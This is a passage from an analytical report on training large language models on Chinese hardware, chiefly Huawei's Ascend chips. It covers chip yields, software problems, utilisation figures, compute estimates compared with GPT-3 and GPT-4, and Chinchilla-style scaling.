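The speech-recognition company iFlytek had more reason than most to move to Huawei, because the strictest US rules covered it. In August 2023 its founder, Liu Qingfeng, said that Chinese companies had until then trained large models on Nvidia chips and had managed only minor tuning without them. He said that "we have basically solved this problem" and that Huawei's chip now matched the A100 (Li, 2023, *iFlytek founder Liu Qingfeng*). Huawei had sent three of its leaders to work on the project.

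Tom's Hardware was cautious about the claim because Huawei had not confirmed that a new GPU existed. In October iFlytek identified the chip as the Ascend 910B, according to Li's *Chinese AI tech giant iFlytek said Huawei's AI chip Ascend 910B reaches the benchmark*. Neither statement included a measurement. Liu was also a customer and partner of Huawei, so his comparison is weak evidence.

In September 2023 Huawei announced a joint project with iFlytek on data-centre networks for large models (Huawei, 2023), and in October the two companies presented Feixing No. 1, a cluster of about 10,000 Ascend processors. They launched a successor a year later with a Hefei company that manages public data assets, according to Yicai Global's *iFLYTEK joined hands with Huawei*. iFlytek used the first cluster for its Spark chatbot models, but did not publish a training log showing how many of the processors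 worked on one job or how well they performed.

There is even less evidence from the state laboratories. Peng Cheng Laboratory followed PanGu-alpha with PengCheng Mind, another language model of about 200 billion parameters for its Ascend cluster. The national supercomputing centre in Tianjin announced a Chinese language model trained on its Tianhe machine in May 2023. Several cities, beginning with Wuhan in 2021, ran Ascend centres that offered computing to local companies and universities. None of these projects appears to have published the processor numbers, training time and speed needed for a comparison with CodeGeeX. The announcements are good evidence that Chinese institutions were trying to train on domestic machines, but they give little indication of how much those institutions achieved.

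### The supply of the Ascend 910B

Huawei's own researchers still used the original 2019 Ascend chip for some work in this period. *PanGu-π*, a Huawei paper from December 2023, describes language models of 1 and 7 billion parameters that the team trained on this chip, which they call the Ascend 910A.

The 910B has 64 gigabytes of memory, twice as much as its predecessor. A cluster of 512 would have held 32.8 terabytes, roughly what Ren, Zhou and colleagues estimated was needed to train PanGu-Sigma without moving anything to the CPUs. Huawei had difficulty making enough of these chips. It turned to SMIC, whose most advanced process was harder to run without the newest foreign equipment. TechPowerUp, citing sources in the Financial Times, reported that the share of working chips had risen from 20% to 40% within a year and that Huawei planned to make 300,000 of the 910B and 100,000 of the 910C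 in 2025. The production numbers are plans and don't show how many chips were delivered.

Yield matters a great deal for a large chip. If a wafer has room for 80 dies, a 20% yield gives 16 good ones and a 40% yield gives 32. The newer 910C joins two dies in one package, so those 32 would make only 16 processors.

Whether SMIC was the only manufacturer is disputed. In October 2024 the analysis firm TechInsights found a die made by TSMC inside a 910B. Huawei said it had not produced any chips through TSMC since the 2020 rule took effect.

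### Missing operators and faulty devices

Software problems persisted on the new chip, the Ascend 910B. *KunPeng* (2025), a neural network that forecasts ocean conditions and is unrelated to Huawei's processors of that name, was trained on eight 910Bs. Huawei's operator library did not properly support two functions the model needed, grid resampling and Fourier transforms, so those steps ran on the CPU. Ordinary language models use neither function. Researchers with less standard designs were more likely to run into such gaps, and they then had to rewrite the model or accept a slower program.

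*On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) gives a harsher account, even though it covers running finished models, which is easier than training them. It describes engineers serving two large models on 16 Ascend 910s. Both models eventually gave correct answers, after the engineers had made twelve changes to the source code and turned off several features meant to increase speed. Low-level device faults kept recurring, and the engineers had to build tools around the system to handle them. They concluded that the hardware was capable and that the engineering effort was the main burden.

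### Models trained on Ascend from 2024 to 2026

Chinese teams have nevertheless trained much larger models on Ascends since 2023, and several have published the speeds that were missing from PanGu-alpha.

| Model | Published | Parameters | Processors | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra (Huawei) | April 2025 | 135 billion, dense | 8,192 | over 52% |
| Pangu Ultra MoE (Huawei) | May 2025 | 718 billion, mixture of experts | about 6,000 | 30.0% |
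| TeleChat2 (China Telecom) | July 2025 | 115 billion, dense | 512 to 6,144 | 33.8% to 36.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, post-training only | June 2026 | 1.6 trillion, mixture of experts | about 1,000 Ascend 910C | above 30% |
| Xing4.1-Preview (China Telecom) | November 2026 | 285 billion, mixture of experts | 8,192 Ascend 910C | no figure in press reports |

The *Pangu Ultra* team reached its utilisation figure in two steps. With eight pipeline stages and, by the paper's formula, 16 microbatches, the processors were idle for 30% of the time. The team gave each processor six short runs of layers, which cut the idle time to 6.8% and brought utilisation to about 43%. Fused operators accounted for most of the remaining gain. One of them starts sending parts of a matrix product to other processors while the chip computes the rest. The team wrote its training program with Megatron, Nvidia's open-source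 software, and a Huawei add-on for it, rather than with MindSpore.

The 52% utilisation matches what Narayanan and colleagues achieved on A100s in 2021. Results outside Huawei were lower. According to *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025), China Telecom had trained its previous model on 640 A100s, then moved to a cluster of up to 8,000 Ascends in Shanghai, where it trained on 10 trillion tokens. It reached 34.1% utilisation on 6,144 of them, about two thirds of what Huawei's own engineers got with a dense model of similar size.

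Some of Pangu Ultra's test results call for caution. The base model scored 97.0 on an English reading test for older pupils, where Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters scored 56.8 and DeepSeek-V3 scored 51.3. On another reading test it scored only 61.0, while Llama and DeepSeek-V3 scored 86 and 89 respectively. Such a large lead on one reading test and a deficit on another suggest differences in the test procedure, or exposure to test material in training, more than a real difference in reading ability. The models scored closer together on some other tests, such as MMLU, where Pangu Ultra scored 85.4, Llama 84.4 and DeepSeek-V3 87.1.

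Mixture-of-experts models were harder to train. For *Pangu Ultra MoE*, Huawei's researchers simulated around 10,000 model shapes to choose one. They found that wide layers suited the Ascend, because it is fast at arithmetic compared with its memory and network links. They also split the all-to-all exchange into one step between servers and another inside each server, and moved experts between processors to even out the load. Utilisation rose from 18.9% on about 4,000 processors to 30.0% on about 6,000. Reported throughput rose from 0.61 to 1.46 million tokens per second, which implies about the same gain per processor.

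*Pangu Pro MoE* (2025) describes another Huawei model from that spring, designed for Ascend hardware, with 72 billion parameters, of which 16.5 billion are active for each token. In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI alleged that the model's parameters resembled those of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 too closely for it to have been trained from scratch. Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied building it on another company's model. The allegation concerns where the parameters came from, so it does not affect the speeds measured for the other Pangu models.

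Two cases from 2026 used the 910C. The first is the post-training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which the Shenzhen government presented as proof that domestic chips could handle top-level training. 金融界's *深圳国产芯片成功训练万亿级 AI 大模型* (2026) names the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute as the organiser and Huawei as one of several partners, although James had called the team Huawei-led. The institute's team, which described the work in *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), adjusted all the model's parameters. This is a demanding test of memory and communication but not a full training run.

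China Telecom's Xing4.1-Preview is stronger evidence, because the company trained the model entirely on Ascends. 量子位's *8192张昇腾训出285B大模型！权重开源，32页训练手册全公开* (2026) reports that the team decided in advance to use fewer than 300 billion parameters in total and fewer than 20 billion per token, to keep the model fast on long tasks. The final model uses 17 billion per token. In November 2026 it came third on the coding list and joint third on the agent list of SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmark. China Telecom released the parameters with a 32-page report on the training. 量子位 remarks that earlier announcements of training on domestic chips often contained only a statement that the run had succeeded and a few scores.

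### Where developers stayed with Nvidia

In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Ascend chips, but had gone back to Nvidia chips for training after persistent technical problems, even with Huawei engineers on site, while keeping Ascends for running the model. DeepSeek reportedly plans to train DeepSeek-V5 on the Ascend 950, which would be its second attempt.

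In June 2026, Shen's *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* still described Chinese laboratories as experimenting with moving the earlier phases of training to domestic chips. Its examples include Meituan's LongCat-2.0-Preview and Zhipu AI's image generator, GLM-Image. Reliability was the open question for larger systems. Digitimes wrote that the test for a 10,000-card Ascend cluster in Shenzhen was whether engineers could keep the processors supplied with data, cooled and connected through a long training run.

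Computing power remained scarce for companies outside this group too. Chi and Xu (2026) report in *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* that in December 2026 the founder of the Chinese company MiniMax gave his new model, M4, 50 points out of 100 and blamed limited computing power. At the same event, a Huawei engineer explained how to run MiniMax's models on Ascend chips, not how to train them.

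## How much computing these runs used, compared with runs abroad

In 2021 China had machines that could have repeated GPT-3's training in days or weeks, but the best-documented runs on Chinese processors used far less computing than GPT-3's training did. A chip shortage was therefore a less obvious explanation for weak results than it was for MiniMax five years later.

### Total operations, run by run

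The rule of six operations per parameter and token puts the runs on one scale, as long as it counts only the parameters that act on each token. For GLM-130B it gives:

6 × 130 billion parameters × 400 billion tokens ≈ 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP

That is almost exactly GPT-3's total. For Wu Dao 2.0, if each token used one expert per layer, it gives:

6 × 4.8 billion parameters × 400 billion tokens ≈ 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP

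This is about 4% of GPT-3's total, or about 6% if each token used two experts. The table compares these runs with GPT-3, Google's PaLM and OpenAI's GPT-4. Its last column comes from the research group Epoch AI's database.

| Run | Chips | Tokens | Active parameters | Operations (FLOP) | Compared with GPT-3 | Epoch AI's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 10,000 V100 | 300 billion | 175 billion | 3.15 × 10^23 | 100% | 3.1 × 10^23 |
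| PanGu-alpha (2021) | 2,048, then 1,024 Ascend 910 | about 40 billion, uncertain | 207 billion | 5.0 × 10^22 | 16% | none |
| Wu Dao 2.0 (2021) | Sunway, number unpublished | 400 billion | 4.8 billion | 1.2 × 10^22 | 4% | none |
| Yuan 1.0 (2021) | 2,128 GPUs | 180 billion | 246 billion | 2.7 × 10^23 | 84% | 3.5 × 10^23 |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan (2021) | V100s and up to 1,920 Ascend 910 | unpublished | 260 billion | disputed | disputed | 1.0 × 10^24 |
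| BaGuaLu, 500 steps (2022) | 48,000 Sunway nodes | perhaps 10 billion | perhaps 5 billion | roughly 3 × 10^20 | 0.1% | none |
| PaLM (2022) | 6,144 TPUs | about 770 billion | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 8 times | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| GLM-130B (2022) | 768 A100 | 400 billion | 130 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 | 99% | 3.5 × 10^23 |
| CodeGeeX (2022) | 1,536 Ascend 910 | 850 billion | 13 billion | 6.6 × 10^22 | 21% | not compared |
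| GPT-4 (2023) | 25,000 GPUs | unpublished | unpublished | 2.1 × 10^25 | 67 times | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| PanGu-Sigma (2023) | 512 Ascend 910 | 329 billion | 13 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 8% | 4.7 × 10^23 |
| DeepSeek LLM 67B (2023) | A100s or H800s, number unpublished | 2 trillion | 67 billion | 8.0 × 10^23 | 2.6 times | not compared |

The GPT-4 total comes only from an Epoch AI estimate, and PaLM's token count is calculated from Epoch AI's total. When developers publish too little, Epoch AI estimates computing from the model and its data, or from the chips and the training time. It labels an estimate "confident" if it should be right to within a factor of three, "likely" for a factor of ten and "speculative" for a factor of 30.

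The two methods give very different estimates for PanGu-Sigma. Epoch AI's figure of 4.7 × 10^23 operations is what 512 Ascend chips would perform in 100 days at about 40% of their peak speed. But the speed Ren, Zhou and colleagues measured works out to about 4% of peak, because the experts had to be moved to and from CPU memory. The estimate from tokens and active parameters is 18 times lower and much more believable.

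Ding and Xiao's estimate for GLM-130B has a similar problem. They list the hardware as 96 A100s, and their total of 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP matches 96 GPUs running for 60 days at 30% of peak. But the cluster had 96 servers with eight GPUs each, and multiplying the total by eight gives 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, close to the other estimates. The estimates for Yuan 1.0 differ for a simpler reason, because Epoch AI's figure matches Inspur's own, which counts eight operations per parameter per token.

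The highest estimate of the computing used to train ERNIE 3.0 Titan is 24 times the lowest. Ding and Xiao list 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP in their table, but in their text they cite Baidu's own estimate of 28 days on 2,048 V100s, which they convert to 3,634 petaflop/s-days, or 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP. That matches GPT-3's total to three digits, so Baidu's researchers may have been describing a run of GPT-3's size rather than measuring their own. Epoch AI's estimate of 10^24 FLOP looks too high, because 1,920 Ascends would have needed more than six months to reach it at CodeGeeX's utilisation, and Baidu was still calling the model undertrained when it published.

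Zeng and colleagues' chart of training loss against tokens supports the figure of 40 billion tokens for PanGu-alpha. That figure implies an inefficient run, though, with roughly ten sequences per step for each copy of the model. This is too few to fill a pipeline of 16 stages, and the chips would have stood idle more than half the time. The 318 billion tokens suggested by the paper's data table would have filled the pipeline and brought the total computing to 3.9 × 10^23 operations, above GPT-3's. Machine time doesn't settle which figure is right, because the team had nearly seven months and, at CodeGeeX's utilisation, the smaller run needs about two weeks and the larger one three and a half months.

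The BaGuaLu row is little more than a guess. It assumes that each step was as large as one of Wu Dao 2.0's and used about as many parameters for each token. At the speed of the BaGuaLu tests, half the machine would have finished all 500 steps in about eight minutes. The money is unlikely to have run out that quickly, so the steps were probably much larger, or much slower, than the estimate assumes.

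Even with these uncertainties, parameter counts are a poor measure of the computing used. The two trillion-parameter Sunway models are at the bottom of the table, and CodeGeeX, with 13 billion parameters, probably took more computing than PanGu-alpha, with 207 billion. The mixture-of-experts design only partly explains the low Sunway totals. Google's Switch Transformer and GLaM also use this design and have 1.6 and 1.2 trillion parameters, but Epoch AI puts their training at 8.2 × 10^22 and 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP, which is 7 and 31 times the total for Wu Dao 2.0.

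Chinese runs on GPUs used about as much computing as GPT-3 but less than its successors. Yuan 1.0 and GLM-130B took about as much as two open models of 2022, Meta's OPT-175B (4.3 × 10^23 operations) and the international BLOOM project's model (3.7 × 10^23). By then Google had trained PaLM with eight times as many operations as GPT-3. DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter model of November 2023 took about 1/26 as many operations as GPT-4.

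### What the machines could have done

The next table shows three of these totals divided by a realistic speed for each machine. The Sunway row uses the 1.18 exaflops that the BaGuaLu team measured. The Fire-Flyer 2 row assumes 30% of peak, below the 42% that High-Flyer reached on 512 GPUs, because a job on all 10,000 would lose more time to communication. The Cloud Brain II row uses the 12% of peak reached in training CodeGeeX.

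| Machine | Assumed speed | GPT-3 | PaLM | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Generation Sunway | 1.18 exaflops | 3 days | 25 days | 7 months |
| Fire-Flyer 2 | 0.94 exaflops | 4 days | 31 days | 8.5 months |
| Cloud Brain II | 0.13 exaflops | 29 days | 7.5 months | 5 years |

The Sunway row is the most hypothetical. The BaGuaLu team measured the machine's speed on a mixture-of-experts model, and nobody has published a test of a dense model of GPT-3's size on the whole machine. A dense model would need far more communication inside each layer, but even at a quarter of the measured speed, training GPT-3 would have taken under two weeks.

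According to Tang's slides, training Wu Dao 2.0 took a week. The same number of operations would have taken 2.7 hours at BaGuaLu's speed of 1.18 exaflops. Wu Dao 2.0's average speed was therefore about 19 petaflops, roughly a sixtieth of BaGuaLu's. The team published neither the number of nodes nor the speed, so any explanation for the gap is an inference.

The run probably occupied only part of the machine. Each step covered 20 million tokens. If the sequences had 1,024 tokens, as CPM's did, each step had about 19,500 sequences, enough for one on each of a fifth of the 96,000 nodes. At BaGuaLu's speed per node, that many nodes would have finished the run in 13 hours. With only 1,550 nodes, it would have taken the full week, and those nodes would still have had five times the memory the model required.

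The program was probably slower too. The BaGuaLu team later reported gains from traffic routing, mixed precision and memory techniques that multiply to a factor of about 17, although they may overlap. If the mid-2021 program had none of these improvements and ran on a fifth of the machine, that would account for the whole gap. Failed starts and time lost to other users may also have added to the week, and the gap would be smaller if the model used a second expert per token.

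### Compute-optimal scaling

A team with a fixed number of operations has to choose between a larger model and more text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, looked for the best choice by training more than 400 models at DeepMind. In one experiment they fixed nine budgets and trained models of different sizes on each. The loss was high for small models, which could not learn enough, and high again for large ones, which had read too little text. In between was a clear minimum. They described the results with a formula:

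loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the penalty for a small model, and the third for too little text. A given computing budget fixes the product N × D, so a team can shrink one penalty only by raising the other.

The two exponents turned out to be nearly equal. When they are equal, the lowest loss for any compute budget comes at the same ratio of tokens to parameters, D/N = (B/A)^(1/α). *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) gives an α of 0.35 and a B 2.85 times A, which makes the ratio 2.85^(1/0.35), or about 20 tokens per parameter, the usual rule of thumb.

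Kaplan and colleagues had earlier favoured increasing model size more than training data. Under their formula, a team with ten times as much computation should train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues would multiply both by about 3.2. They attributed part of the difference to the earlier experiments' use of the same training schedule for every model. Short runs looked worse than they were because their results were taken partway through a long schedule.

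Hoffmann and colleagues then used the same amount of computing as Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model, to train a model a quarter of the size on more than four times the text. Their model, Chinchilla, scored 67.6% on the MMLU test, against Gopher's 60.0%. This was the only such comparison they made at full scale, but the gap was large and Chinchilla also did better on most of their other tests.

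The table applies the rule of 20 to the dense models above. The last two columns show what the same number of operations could have trained.

| Model | Tokens per parameter | Best size for the same operations | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 1.7 | 51 billion | 1.0 trillion |
| PanGu-alpha | 0.2 | 20 billion | 0.4 trillion |
| Yuan 1.0 | 0.7 | 47 billion | 0.9 trillion |
| GLM-130B | 3.1 | 51 billion | 1.0 trillion |
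| DeepSeek LLM 67B | 30 | 82 billion | 1.6 trillion |

PanGu-alpha is the extreme case. Training its 207 billion parameters by this rule would have required about 4.1 trillion tokens, 16 times its whole corpus, and 5.1 × 10^24 FLOP. That would have taken all of Cloud Brain II about 16 months at CodeGeeX's utilisation. At that size, the model would therefore have been undertrained even if the team had kept the second thousand processors for the rest of the run.

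The team could not have known the rule, which was published eleven months after the team's paper. American and British laboratories made the same mistake less severely. Megatron-Turing NLG, with 530 billion parameters, was trained on half a token per parameter. The rule covers dense models, so it can't be used to work out how much text Wu Dao 2.0's experts needed, and it minimises only the computing used in training. Developers who expect many users now train on far more text than it recommends, to get a small model that needs little computing to run. Meta used about 1,900 tokens per parameter for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

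### Why so much capacity went unused

In a full year at BaGuaLu's speed, the New Generation Sunway would perform 3.7 × 10^25 operations, nearly twice GPT-4's training total. The largest language-model run known from the machine's first year would take less than three hours at that speed. Fire-Flyer 2's GPUs, by contrast, were almost always busy, but with a very large number of small jobs.

Budgets and competing users limited several runs. The PanGu-alpha team gave up half its processors midway for other experiments, the BaGuaLu team stopped for lack of money, and the GLM-130B group spent months looking for a sponsor. Ding and Xiao report that Alibaba also shortened its run for PLUG, a 27-billion-parameter language model, from a planned 120 days on 128 A100s to 35 days.

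These organisations could afford large training runs. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) estimates that a run of 10^23 FLOP cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more at December 2023 cloud prices. On that basis, repeating GPT-3's training would have cost roughly one million to a few million dollars, and more in 2021, when chips were slower. The Beijing Academy's programme for individual scientists had a budget of about $7.5 million a year. So when money for large runs was short, it was mostly because the people who controlled the money and the machines preferred other uses.

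The totals above also understate the computing the laboratories used. Epoch AI compared the spending that MiniMax and Zhipu AI disclosed before their stock-market listings with estimates for their published models, and found that final training runs took less than half of their research computing. The same was true of OpenAI. If this held in 2021, experiments and failed attempts may have used several times the operations in the table. Even then, language models would have used very little of the Sunway machine's capacity.

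Software accounts for more of the gap in computing on Chinese chips than on Nvidia's. An Ascend 910 had about four fifths of an A100's peak speed, but did only about a quarter of its work at the utilisations that CodeGeeX and High-Flyer achieved. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as "bug-prone, poorly-documented, and unstable" and predicts that developers will keep preferring Western chips for training while they can get them. Poor software also takes up skilled people's time. Tsinghua KEG credits the university's PACMAN group, several of whose members had written BaGuaLu, with helping to fix most of the bugs that delayed GLM-130B. Some of those bugs were in American training programs running on a new model. Few people in China had the group's experience in 2022. But a fourfold difference in speed cannot explain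 why a machine did only a few hours' work in a year, and it does not apply to clusters of Nvidia GPUs.

A lack of Chinese text explains less than it seems to. Zeng and colleagues had to build their own corpus, partly because the large WuDaoCorpora collection was open only to selected partners. But they used less than a sixth of what they built, if the figure of 40 billion tokens is right. Inspur's 5-terabyte corpus held about 1.2 trillion tokens at PanGu-alpha's ratio of tokens to bytes. With the operations it used for Yuan 1.0, the company could have trained a 47-billion-parameter model on 0.9 trillion of them. It therefore had enough text and GPUs for a model close to Chinchilla's recipe five months before DeepMind published it. Teams could also add English text, as Tang's group did for half of GLM-130B's tokens. Text would have become a real limit only for a well-trained dense model with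 hundreds of billions of parameters.

The preference for more parameters over more training text came partly from the research of the time and partly from what earned attention. The scaling formula of Kaplan and colleagues encouraged large models everywhere, and in China national pride added to this. Ding and Xiao describe official announcements that stressed superiority over Western models, and quote an expert at the Beijing Academy who compared the development of large models to "an arms race in AI". Parameter counts are easy to compare in a headline, and the mixture-of-experts design made it possible to raise them with little extra computing. These motives explain Wu Dao 2.0, M6-10T and the BaGuaLu tests well, since all had very large parameter counts and used little computing in training, but they are a weaker explanation for GLM-130B and Yuan 1.0, whose teams used about as much computing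 as OpenAI had. Ding and Xiao note that the race for size eased after Chinchilla.

Priorities explain how teams divided their operations, but not why they had so few. Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, few people with money believed that a larger run would produce something worth the cost. Liang Wenfeng was an exception by his own account, but even his cluster trained no known large language model before 2023. Epoch AI's database lists only three Chinese runs above 10^23 FLOP before that year: Yuan 1.0, ERNIE 3.0 Titan and GLM-130B. By April 2024, Rahman and colleagues counted 19 from China out of 81 worldwide. The count rose while the United States was tightening its chip rules. Chinese companies also bought many more GPUs in 2023, because they now wanted to train language models.

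Not everyone had doubts, since Tang's team began Wu Dao within months of GPT-3. Chip supply could also explain the timing, because some of the new runs used H800s, which were faster than any chip on sale in China in 2021. But several companies could have bought enough A100s to repeat the GLM-130B run at any time before September 2022.

### When computing power became the limit

The gap with foreign laboratories began to widen well before the chip restrictions. Epoch AI found that from October 2021 the computing used to train leading Chinese language models grew 2.9-fold a year, compared with 4.8-fold for models from elsewhere. The date is approximate, because another way of fitting the data puts the change in April 2021, and the fit depends on uncertain totals such as ERNIE 3.0 Titan's. In January 2025 Epoch AI estimated that Chinese developers, at their own rate of growth, would need about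 two years to reach the foreign totals of that time.

By then Chinese laboratories did lack computing power, although Huawei was able to train a very large model, Pangu Ultra, on a cluster of Chinese chips. Epoch AI estimates that the run used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, more than 200 times PanGu-alpha's probable total and about half of GPT-4's. It came two years after GPT-4, and foreign laboratories had increased their computing further by then. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. According to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*, Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American laboratories had 10 to 100 times as much computing power as Chinese ones.

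Domestic production was not closing the gap. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a September 2026 estimate that Huawei would make less than 4% as much AI computing power that year as Nvidia, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 without foreign memory chips. In 2021 a Chinese laboratory could have made its largest run many times larger by using an existing machine for longer. By 2026 the leading developers could not get as much computing power as they could use.
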